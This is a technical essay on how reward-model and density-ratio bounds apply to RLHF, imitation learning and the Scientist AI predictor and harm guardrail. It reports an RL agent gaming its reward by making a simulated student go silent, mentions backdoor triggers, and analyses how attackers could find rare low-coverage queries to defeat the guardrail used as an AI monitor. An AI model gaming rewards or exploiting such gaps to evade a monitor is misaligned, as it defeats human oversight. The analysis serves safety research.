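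The 2024 paper applies the chi-square penalty during training. It starts from the chi-square bound on the average absolute error, √((1 + χ²)·ε), and applies it to rewards. A chi-square penalty therefore acts directly on the factor by which reward errors can grow. A KL penalty controls this factor only loosely, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and a very large χ².

An example from that paper shows the difference. There are four possible responses, and the developer has n comparisons between pairs of base responses:

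| Response | Base probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

There is a substantial probability that the data contain neither rare response. Nothing in the data then shows which is good, and the learned reward may reverse them. With n = 100 and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives 60% of its probability to the bad response, and its true average reward is 0.20. A stronger KL penalty helps at first but leaves more probability on the poor response, so the true average never exceeds 0.42. With a chi-square penalty of β = 0.25 instead, the bad response gets only 2%, and the average is 0.49, almost as high as the safe response's 0.5. Huang and colleagues extend the example to show that KL-regularized training can fail at every β.

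Their practical method changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. It replaces ln w in the loss with w + ln w. They prove that the number of response pairs it needs depends on the chi-square factor of the policy it is measured against. Methods without this protection generally need data that cover every policy training might produce. The guarantee assumes that the model class contains the optimal regularized policy, and it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range R.

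### A small KL divergence from an imitator

A KL penalty can also fail because of what the base model has learned. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to a model that imitates a person without being close to the person. The penalty therefore may not make the policy behave like the people whose text the model learned from, as developers hope it will. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and the base model gives it a probability of 0.001. The KL divergence from the person to the model can be only about 0.001, which makes the model an excellent imitator. But a policy identical to the base model has an infinite divergence from the person, even though its divergence from the base model is 0.

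An optimizer can make such an action far more frequent. If an event has probability p under the base model, a policy that makes it certain and otherwise follows the model has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the model. A budget of 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) permits any behaviour with a base probability of at least 1 in 22,026. The formula for best-of-N gives 10 nats for the best of about 60,000 samples and 20 nats for the best of 1.3 billion.

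Cohen and colleagues prove that for an ideal Bayesian imitator, a small budget can be enough for nearly optimal pursuit of the reward, whatever the person would have done. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the person, and an event that has never happened but is simple to describe.
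2. Build a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event occurs and then pursues the reward. Its program is longer by some number of bits Δ, which covers descriptions of the event and the reward, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. Both hypotheses have made identical predictions so far, so the data have not changed their relative weights.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator gives reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). A policy can switch to it for a one-off KL cost of about Δ bits, however long it continues afterwards.

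If Δ is 20 bits, or about 14 nats, the density ratio is about a million. More training data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event still to come, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so a further experiment used the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral generated the student's replies. The agent's reward was another model's rating of how positive those replies were, and its policy could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats per episode of 256 tokens. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half a point. They used most of their allowed divergence on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the pattern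 would continue.

When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer episodes with the same total budget, the agents were silent at least as often, although their divergence per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. They consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have such a silent teacher, but they did not measure this. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can stay close to an imitator and still behave in simple, unhuman ways. It does not test the proof's assumption that highly rewarded behaviour is generally simple.

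Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, the pessimistic probability never exceeds the person's own, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help is finite, so requests become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently.

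### Repeated decisions

An agent that makes many decisions in a row can drift much further from its base policy. The ratios of the single decisions multiply, like those of the tokens in a long text. The environment's responses to each action are equally probable under both policies and cancel, so for a whole sequence of states and actions (a *trajectory*)

w(trajectory) = product over t of Q(aₜ|sₜ)/P(aₜ|sₜ),

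where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ the action. An agent that picks the best of 16 actions at each step has a limit of 16 for one decision, about a million for five and 10²⁴ for twenty. The same multiplication weakens quantilizers, which MIRI says behave poorly in repeated games.

One remedy is to select among complete policies instead of single actions, as Carey does. A quantilizer over policies has a ratio of at most 1/q for the entire episode. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a variant for Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In this variant, the unknown penalty applies to the process instead of a single action.

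Trajectory ratios are also unnecessarily pessimistic if the error at each step depends only on the current state and action. The relevant ratio is then between how often the new policy and the training data reach each state and action. Its maximum is the *concentrability coefficient* that reinforcement learning theory often assumes to be finite. Over T steps,

total expected error ≤ T × coefficient × ε.

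With a coefficient of 16, an ε of 0.001 and 20 steps, the bound is 0.32, although the limit on the trajectory ratio is 10²⁴. The coefficient can be this small if many trajectories pass through the same states. In a conversation, the state is everything said so far, so few trajectories share states, and the coefficient may be as large as the trajectory ratio.

In imitation learning, an agent's own mistakes can shift the distribution of states it visits. Suppose an agent trained on an expert's demonstrations chooses a wrong action with average probability ε in the states the expert visits. One mistake can take it to a state that the demonstrations never include, where the density ratio is infinite, and it may go on making mistakes until the end. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, nevertheless prove a finite bound. If the task lasts T steps and each step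 costs at most 1, the agent's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²·ε.

The agent can leave the expert's states only by first making a mistake in one of them. The probability of a first mistake at a given step is at most the error rate at that step, and the extra cost from then on is at most T. Summing over T steps gives a bound of T²·ε, which is 10 for T = 100 and ε = 0.001. The true extra cost is 4.9 if the agent can never recover from a first mistake and the error rate is the same at each step, and about 0.1 if it can always recover at once.

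Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, remove the shift by collecting different data. In their method, DAgger, the agent acts, the expert says what to do in the states the agent reached, and the agent is trained on the combined data. The extra cost then grows in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from a single mistake at limited cost. DAgger requires an expert who is available throughout training.

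Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that demonstrations alone can do better than T² suggests. They train with logarithmic loss and measure the error over complete trajectories. For a deterministic expert, a finite class of policies that contains the expert, and n demonstrations, the extra cost is of order

(largest total cost of an episode) × ln(number of policies)/n.

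This result doesn't depend explicitly on T. The number of steps can still affect it through the largest total cost or the size of the class, for example if the agent has to learn a separate rule for every step. The result doesn't contradict the earlier bound, because an error rate of ε per step can mean an error rate of up to T·ε per trajectory.

### The coverage principle

Selection can only find good responses that the base model already produces with some probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study whether ordinary language-model training ensures this. In their setting, Q is the distribution of the training text and P is the distribution that the model learned from it. The *coverage profile* at N is the share of responses from the text for which the model's probability is too low by a factor of N or more:

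Cov_N = Q(w ≥ N).

The truncated bound's allowance for queries with large ratios is nearly the same quantity as Cov_N. Best-of-N can reach responses with a ratio well below N, but mostly not those with a ratio far above it. Chen and colleagues prove that when correctness can be checked reliably, the failure rate of best-of-N relative to a successful policy is of the same order as Cov_N for that policy, up to a constant multiple of N. If the text contains a correct response 10% of the time and Cov_(N/10) for the text is 1%, the failure rate is at most about 10%. Good coverage also helps when the reward model is unreliable. If 16 draws are enough to find a good response, the reward error can grow by a factor of at most 16, but if it takes 10,000 draws, the bound on that error may be vacuous.

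Developers usually monitor cross-entropy, the average logarithmic loss on text. It equals the KL divergence from the text to the model plus a constant that training can't change. The KL divergence is the average of ln w, while coverage depends only on how often w is large. One implies a bound on the other,

Cov_N ≤ KL/(ln N − 1),

but the bound is often weak. With a KL divergence of 5 nats for a complete response and N = 10,000, it allows 61% of responses to be out of reach. The divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to grow with length, and at 50 nats the bound is vacuous.

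The KL divergence can exaggerate the problem. Suppose there are two possible responses, one with a true probability of 0.001, and the training data consist of 500 samples. There is a 61% chance that the rare response never appears, in which case the model that best fits the data gives it zero probability and the KL divergence is infinite. But that response accounts for only 0.1% of the true probability, so Cov_N is 0.001 for every N above about 1.

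Chen and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. They assume that the model class contains the true distribution and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood on n samples. Their bound on Cov_N then has two terms: the complexity of the class at fine resolution divided by n·ln N, and its complexity at very coarse resolution divided by n. Neither term explicitly contains the response length or the largest density ratio. In the proof, a model that gives many sampled responses less than 1/N of their true probability has a log-likelihood at least ln N lower than the true distribution's on each of them, so it can't be the best fit.

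For a simple class of sequence models with few parameters, the coverage bound barely depends on response length, whereas the KL divergence can be at least H/(4n) for responses of H tokens. When the number of parameters is very large, the coverage bound depends on how many tokens are hard to predict from the preceding text. That number should usually be much smaller than H, since most tokens are nearly determined by what comes before them.

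Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each small batch of data and lacks the same guarantee. Chen and colleagues construct a case where, after s steps with a constant step size, Cov_N is still at least of order H/(s·ln N). Some prompts produce gradients that grow with length and require small steps, which make the model learn too slowly on other prompts. Dividing each gradient by roughly its size removes the explicit dependence on H.

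Chen and colleagues measured these effects on a synthetic graph-reasoning task where the true distribution is known. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to response length, but coverage did not worsen as responses got longer. During training, the divergence fell steadily while coverage sometimes deteriorated. For large N, coverage predicted better than KL divergence whether at least one of N attempts would succeed. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence would therefore have given a worse base for best-of-N than some earlier checkpoints. On ordinary text, neither coverage nor KL divergence can be computed, because the true probabilities are unknown. For that case, they propose a tournament that compares the saved checkpoints. On the graph task, the tournament selected models that did better with many attempts.

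## What the bounds give a predictor trained toward a Bayesian posterior

The Scientist AI is a design for a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a safer alternative to AI agents. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made a formal case for the safety of its central part, the predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the system was still under construction in November 2026.

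Given a statement and a context, the predictor outputs a probability f that the statement is true. The correct value is the posterior probability p, which follows from a fixed prior and dataset. Before training, developers rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. A measured temperature is recorded as a fact, while for a newspaper's forecast the only fact recorded is that the newspaper published it, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that the forecast is true.

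Training minimises J, a loss averaged over a training-query distribution P. Bengio and colleagues require J to be 0 if every answer equals the posterior and positive otherwise, but they don't give a formula. If the loss on each query is the logarithmic excess KL(p‖f), J is the training excess loss ε. The correct answer to a query doesn't depend on the distribution the query is drawn from, and the excess is never negative, so the density-ratio bounds apply.

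To decide whether to release each answer, a guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate the probability p of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a threshold α or more. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched to build the system, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor's answer is 55%, but it estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds it. The guardrail is therefore only as reliable as the predictor's estimates of harm.

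### From training loss to deployed answers

In their accuracy argument, Bengio and colleagues assume that as training continues, the share of deployment queries on which f differs noticeably from p goes to 0. From this they prove that confident falsehoods become rare. For a tolerance of 0.1, a confident falsehood is an answer below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1, or an answer above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9.

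A density-ratio bound can replace the assumption with a calculation. Each such falsehood costs at least KL(0.1‖0.05) = 0.021 nats, so at J = 0.0001 they make up at most 0.5% of training queries. Their share of deployment queries is at most W times larger, or about 5% for W = 10. Once W exceeds about 200, the bound excludes nothing. More generally, Pinsker's inequality and Markov's inequality give

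Q(|f − p| > δ) ≤ W·J/(2δ²).

If W is finite and J goes to 0, the right-hand side goes to 0 for every δ, which is what the paper assumes.

A finite W isn't needed in the limit as the loss J approaches 0. If every query has positive training probability, each answer equals its posterior value when J is 0 and approaches that value as J approaches 0. A fixed deployment distribution over a countable list of queries puts nearly all its weight on finitely many of them, so the share of bad answers also approaches 0. This argument doesn't show how small J has to be.

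Every answer can converge without all of them ever being accurate at the same time. Number the queries 1, 2, 3 and so on, with training probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose that after stage t of training, the predictor answers 0.01 instead of 0.99 on query t and is right on all the others. Each answer converges, because it is wrong at only one stage. The error on query t is 4.5 nats, so J is 4.5/2^t, which falls to 0.0000043 by stage 20. Users with fixed habits would rarely ask query t late in training, but someone who always asks whichever query the predictor currently gets wrong would get a false answer every time.

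At a given loss J, the excess on a single query x can still be as large as J/P(x). The paper limits the length of queries, so a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many, and a small enough J would guarantee every answer. But a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. If the queries include all of these, at least one has a training probability below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹, and J would have to be even smaller than that to guarantee its answer.

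Bengio and colleagues argue that because the target is the posterior, generalising from training to deployment reduces to minimising the loss J. This is correct at J = 0, but when J is positive, P still determines where the remaining errors can be.

### A safety query that training barely covers

The paper also requires training to give a minimum total weight to safety queries, the guardrail's questions about harm. Suppose this weight is 1% and J has fallen to 0.0001 nats. Safety queries are a subset of the training queries, so their average excess is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, their root mean squared probability error is at most about 0.07.

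One class of safety queries, such as questions about a particular kind of laboratory accident, might hold one ten-thousandth of the safety weight and have a training weight of 0.000001. If the posterior probability of harm is 0.99 throughout this class and the predictor always answers 0.01, the class adds only 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ to J, less than a twentieth of the total. The average over all safety queries rises by 0.00045 nats and stays well within its guarantee.

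| Queries | Training weight | Largest average excess at J = 0.0001 | J needed to guarantee 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training queries | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| All safety queries | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One class of safety queries | 0.000001 | 100 (no useful limit) | 0.00000001 |

Even the guarantee for safety queries as a whole is weaker than it looks, because the guardrail compares log-odds. Suppose a harm has a probability of 0.5% if the answer goes out and 0.05% if it doesn't. A predictor that gives 0.05% in both cases is wrong about the first by less than half a percentage point, or 0.007 nats. It could make this error on every safety query about what happens if the answer goes out and still meet the guarantee of 0.01. But the guardrail would then detect no increase in risk, even though the true odds of harm are ten times higher if the answer goes out.

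An exact posterior would avoid all of these problems. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the true probability of harm by the highest probability that any sufficiently plausible theory assigns to it. If the true theory has positive prior weight, a suitable plausibility threshold makes the bound hold with high probability in every context at once, even if the data-generating process changes over time. This result involves no query distribution because an exact posterior has no excess loss on any query. The paper lists the errors of a learned approximation as an open problem.

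### The reply from rarity

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after finite training the predictor may be overconfident on rare queries. Their safety argument concerns harms that need many wrong answers that all err in the same direction. For example, a chatbot might damage its users' mental health through a long series of replies, each of which the guardrail wrongly accepts. A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering.

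Their theorem groups predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when training starts from random initial settings. Let C_bad be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R.

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R, so the average share over bands is also at most C_bad × R.

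C_bad has the same role as a density ratio, with predictors in place of queries. The initial distribution of predictors within a band corresponds to P, the trained distribution to Q, and the loss is 1 for a dangerous predictor and 0 for any other. C_bad can be smaller than the largest ratio between the two distributions because it only has to bound the average ratio among dangerous predictors. The theorem assumes this limit on how much training changes the distribution, just as the accuracy argument assumes convergence in deployment.

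C_bad can be large if R is small enough. If R is 10⁻³⁰, training could make dangerous predictors 10²⁷ times as common and the bound would still be 0.001. But training is extremely selective. If it ends up in a region that held 10⁻³⁰ of a band's initial probability, the ratio there averages 10³⁰, which could cancel the initial rarity of dangerous predictors if they are concentrated there.

The main support for a moderate C_bad is that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call such training *consequence-invariant*. It removes the most obvious reason for training to favour dangerous predictors. Dangerous predictors could still become more common by accident if something that training does respond to, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss, correlates with danger. Bengio and colleagues expect this effect to depend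 on the few dimensions of error that matter for the harm and not on the huge number of queries. They don't prove this, and consequence-invariance alone doesn't imply it.

### When dangerous predictors are rare

The case for a small R is geometric. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes agentic predictors as filling an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. The 2026 paper proves a version of this for errors that are equally likely to point in any direction. If errors have 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter for the harm, those 100 contain 1% of the total squared error on average. At most about 3 in a billion predictors are dangerous if danger requires those dimensions to contain 2% of the error, but the bound rises to 78% if 1.1% is enough.

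Errors within a loss band are more likely to point toward queries with little training weight, because errors on those queries add less to the loss. Suppose d queries each contribute J/d to the loss. With J = 0.0001, a query of average weight, 1/d, has an excess loss of 0.0001 nats, while a query with a ten-thousandth of that weight has an excess loss of 1 nat. Large errors on such low-weight queries would be normal for predictors in this band. Bengio and colleagues note in general terms that harmful errors may no longer be rare if they lie in directions that barely affect the loss. Poor coverage of safety queries can therefore weaken the safety theorem as well as the accuracy argument.

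Even common errors cause the harms in question only if they all understate the risk. If 100 errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability that all of them understate the risk would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If a single mistaken belief caused all 100, it would be 1/2. The chatbot example depends just as much on whether errors are independent. It involves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users and supposes that 1% of predictors make any given error. The probability that a predictor makes all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ if they are independent, a figure the paper offers only as an illustration, and 1% if they share a single cause.

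Neural networks can learn such shared causes, as the language models poisoned by Souly and colleagues did with their trigger phrase. Although that behaviour came from planted examples, it shows that wrong answers to many different queries need not be independent.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic error would conflict with the predictor's other answers. If the predictor understates the risk of an accident, its answers to paraphrases of the question, or to questions about the accident's causes, should contradict that estimate, and the loss penalises contradictions. This would help if training compared the rare question with common ones often enough. But if the penalty is also an average over training queries, a contradiction that arises only in a class of queries with a millionth of the weight adds as little to the loss as the original error.

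Experiments can refute the claim that R is small more easily than they can confirm it. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors among trained ones with similar losses, and checking whether gradients or other training signals predict which ones are dangerous. If 1,000 independent training runs produced no dangerous predictor, the 95% upper limit on their probability would still be about 0.3%. Bengio and colleagues say that neither R nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. They suggest that readers who doubt the limit on C_bad can rely on a simpler result, which is that the guarded system becomes safe as the predictor approaches the posterior. This result requires the posterior's own guardrail to be adequate, as well as the assumption about deployment that the density ratio was meant to replace.

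The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial queries or harms that a single wrong answer can cause. An attacker can supply the coordination that the predictor lacks. Suppose a predictor has 20 unrelated errors, each on a class with a millionth of the training weight. Ordinary users might never encounter them in a harmful combination, but an attacker who finds all 20 can use them in whatever order the plan requires. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the system as a monitor for frontier AI systems. In that role, another AI's proposed actions would determine many of the queries, and the 2024 paper already raises the question of how to keep an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in a risk estimator.

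### Training on expected deployment queries

A developer who can predict deployment queries can include them in training. Let Q̂ be the predicted distribution, and let a share a of training queries come from it:

P′ = (1 − a)P + a·Q̂.

If the prediction is correct, deployment is a subpopulation of P′ with share a, so no density ratio exceeds 1/a. The average excess in deployment is then at most J/a, where J is now the loss under P′. With a = 0.1 and J = 0.0001, the bound is 0.001 nats, which corresponds to a root mean squared error of at most 0.022. The other training queries keep 90% of their weight, so their bounds rise by only a ninth.

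A developer who knows that users will ask the rare safety queries can greatly tighten the bound for them. If these queries make up 1% of Q̂, their training weight rises from a millionth to about a thousandth, and the bound on their average excess falls from 100 nats to 0.1.

The guarantee depends on how well Q̂ predicts the deployment queries. Suppose 1% of deployment queries are of a kind missing from both P and Q̂, and the predictor's answers always stay between 0.01 and 0.99. These unexpected queries can then add as much as 0.046 nats to the average error, while the expected ones add at most 0.001. An attacker will look for the unexpected queries. Developers can add known attacks to Q̂, which limits the error on repeated attacks of the same kind but not on new ones.

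### Minimum weights for classes of queries

As a second remedy, which doesn't require a prediction, the developer can divide queries into classes and give each class a training weight of at least m. The average excess within any class is then at most J/m. If the distribution of queries within each class stays the same, this limit also holds for deployment as a whole, however the mix of classes changes.

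The paper sets a single minimum weight for safety queries as a group, so one class could have almost no weight. If 100 classes shared the 1% equally, each would have a weight of 0.0001 and the bound would be 1 nat. Raising the total safety weight to 50% would lower the bound to 0.02 nats. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so with k classes the factor 1/m is at least k. Dividing queries more finely therefore makes the guarantee more specific but weaker.

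To keep training indifferent to consequences, the paper's conditions also include equal weight for queries about future outcomes that the prior can't distinguish. This may limit how much weight safety queries can have. If each safety query had nine such counterparts outside the safety group, safety queries could make up at most a tenth of training. With 100 equal classes, the bound would then be 0.1 nats.

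Minimum weights protect against an attacker who only changes how often each class comes up, but they protect much less against one who chooses individual queries, because that attacker needs only one query with a large error. A class with an average excess of 0.01 nats can contain queries where the predictor answers 0.01 instead of 0.99, as long as those queries make up no more than 0.2% of the class in training.

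### Abstaining where coverage is poor

The system could also refuse to answer queries that training barely covered. If it answers only when the density ratio is at most M, the answered queries contribute at most M·J to the average excess. For M = 100 and J = 0.0001, this bound is 0.01 nats, or about 0.011 nats per answered query if the system answers 90% of the time.

The existing guardrail abstains when the predicted probability of harm is high, so it doesn't test whether training covered the query. In the dangerous case, the predicted probability is wrongly low. An answer of 0.01 doesn't look uncertain either, so a separate test of coverage is needed. Most long texts never appear word for word in training, so this test would have to rely on classes of queries or on similarity to training queries. It would also have to assume that errors are alike within a class or among similar queries.

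Disagreement between related answers is another possible warning sign. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven frontier models, none trained as a Scientist AI, obey the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z)·P(X | z).

Here z might be whether a news source is careful, and X whether its report is true. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer for P(X) with the sum. The average gap ranged from 0.08 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. A system can measure this gap without knowing the right answer, so it could abstain when the gap is large.

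Part of the correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps above 0.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 had only four. A small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy, since the same mistaken belief can affect both the direct answer and the sum. Even when the gap was at most 0.1, the models' average errors were between 0.21 and 0.41 log-odds.

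A third option is to abstain whenever any plausible theory predicts harm, as in the 2024 paper. Its experiment used a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that exploded if a reward was too high. The guardrail considered 1,024 possible rules for the rewards. When it took even fairly implausible rules into account, it prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With moderate settings, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction. The experiment had a posterior over a short list of rules, so it doesn't show how the method would work with a neural network's approximation of a posterior.

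Abstention offers more protection against attackers than reweighting, because it can block queries that nobody anticipated. But a guarantee for individual answers based on training probability alone would cover very few queries. With J = 0.0001, an excess of at most 0.01 nats is certain only for queries with a training probability of at least 0.01, and there can be no more than 100 of those. Any broader test of coverage relies on assumptions about similarity, and an attacker can search for queries that violate them. An attacker could also provoke refusals. Bengio and colleagues treat withholding an answer as the cautious choice only where doing nothing is safe, and doing nothing may not be safe for a system that controls medical equipment.

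### Continued training on deployed queries

Developers could also record users' queries and train on them. If a share a of the next round's queries comes from the previous period's records, the density ratio in the new period is at most 1/a times the largest ratio between the two periods. Slow changes in use then loosen the bound only a little. But the right answers are posterior probabilities, which nobody can look up, and unlike DAgger, this method has no expert to supply them. A recorded query helps only if a wrong answer to it can raise the loss, for example by conflicting with the data or with related answers.

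Whether this fits the paper's ban on feedback from consequences depends on what the developer records and when training uses it. Rewarding the predictor because its answers led to good outcomes would clearly violate the ban, and so would adding observed outcomes to the dataset during the same training run. The paper allows later observations only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a new run, whose target is a new posterior.

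Recording only the queries leaves the posterior and the minimum of J unchanged, but earlier answers still influence which queries arrive. Suppose the predictor wrongly tells users that a chemical is safe, and they stop asking about it. The chemical then receives less weight in later training, so the error is more likely to persist. An error that prompted many follow-up questions would receive more weight and probably disappear. The process therefore favours errors that discourage questions, even though no one has rewarded the predictor for discouraging them. The resulting query distribution would also break the rule that interchangeable futures have equal weight, since the records come only from the future that happened.

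Updating the query distribution during a run is therefore hard to reconcile with the paper's conditions. Starting a new run with a fixed query distribution comes closer to meeting them, but the same selection can occur across runs, and the safety theorem covers only a single run. Developers could reduce this selection by using queries from people who have not yet seen the predictor's answers, such as each new user's first question.

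Attackers can exploit continued training as well. New runs may correct the errors behind known attacks, but attackers can then search the updated predictor for other errors. Someone who sends many queries on one subject can also shift training weight away from the subject of a planned attack. A minimum weight for each class would limit this shift, however many queries are recorded.
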